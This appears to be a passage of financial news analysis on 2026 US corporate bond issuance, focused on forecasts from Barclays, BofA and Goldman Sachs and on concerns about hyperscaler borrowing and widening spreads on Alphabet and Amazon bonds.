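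Forecasts for the whole US corporate bond market look too low. Companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds by the end of August, about 30% more than in the same period a year earlier. Barclays had forecast that sales would grow 11.8% to $2.46 trillion for the year. To reach that total, companies needed to sell only $140 billion a month from September to December, after selling almost $240 billion a month through August.

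In February BofA argued that investors were prepared for up to $300 billion of hyperscaler bonds and that only a much larger amount would do harm. The known total stayed below $300 billion, but spreads on Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds widened anyway. Either investors were less prepared than BofA thought, or they were already concerned about borrowing after 2026. In September Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026.

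Vishwas Patkar of Morgan Stanley had been right to expect trouble without a wave of defaults, but the trouble was mostly confined to technology companies. Brill said spreads on US investment-grade bonds as a whole were still below 80 basis points at the end of November. He expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Invesco was keeping some cash back because Brill expected the bonds to get cheaper.
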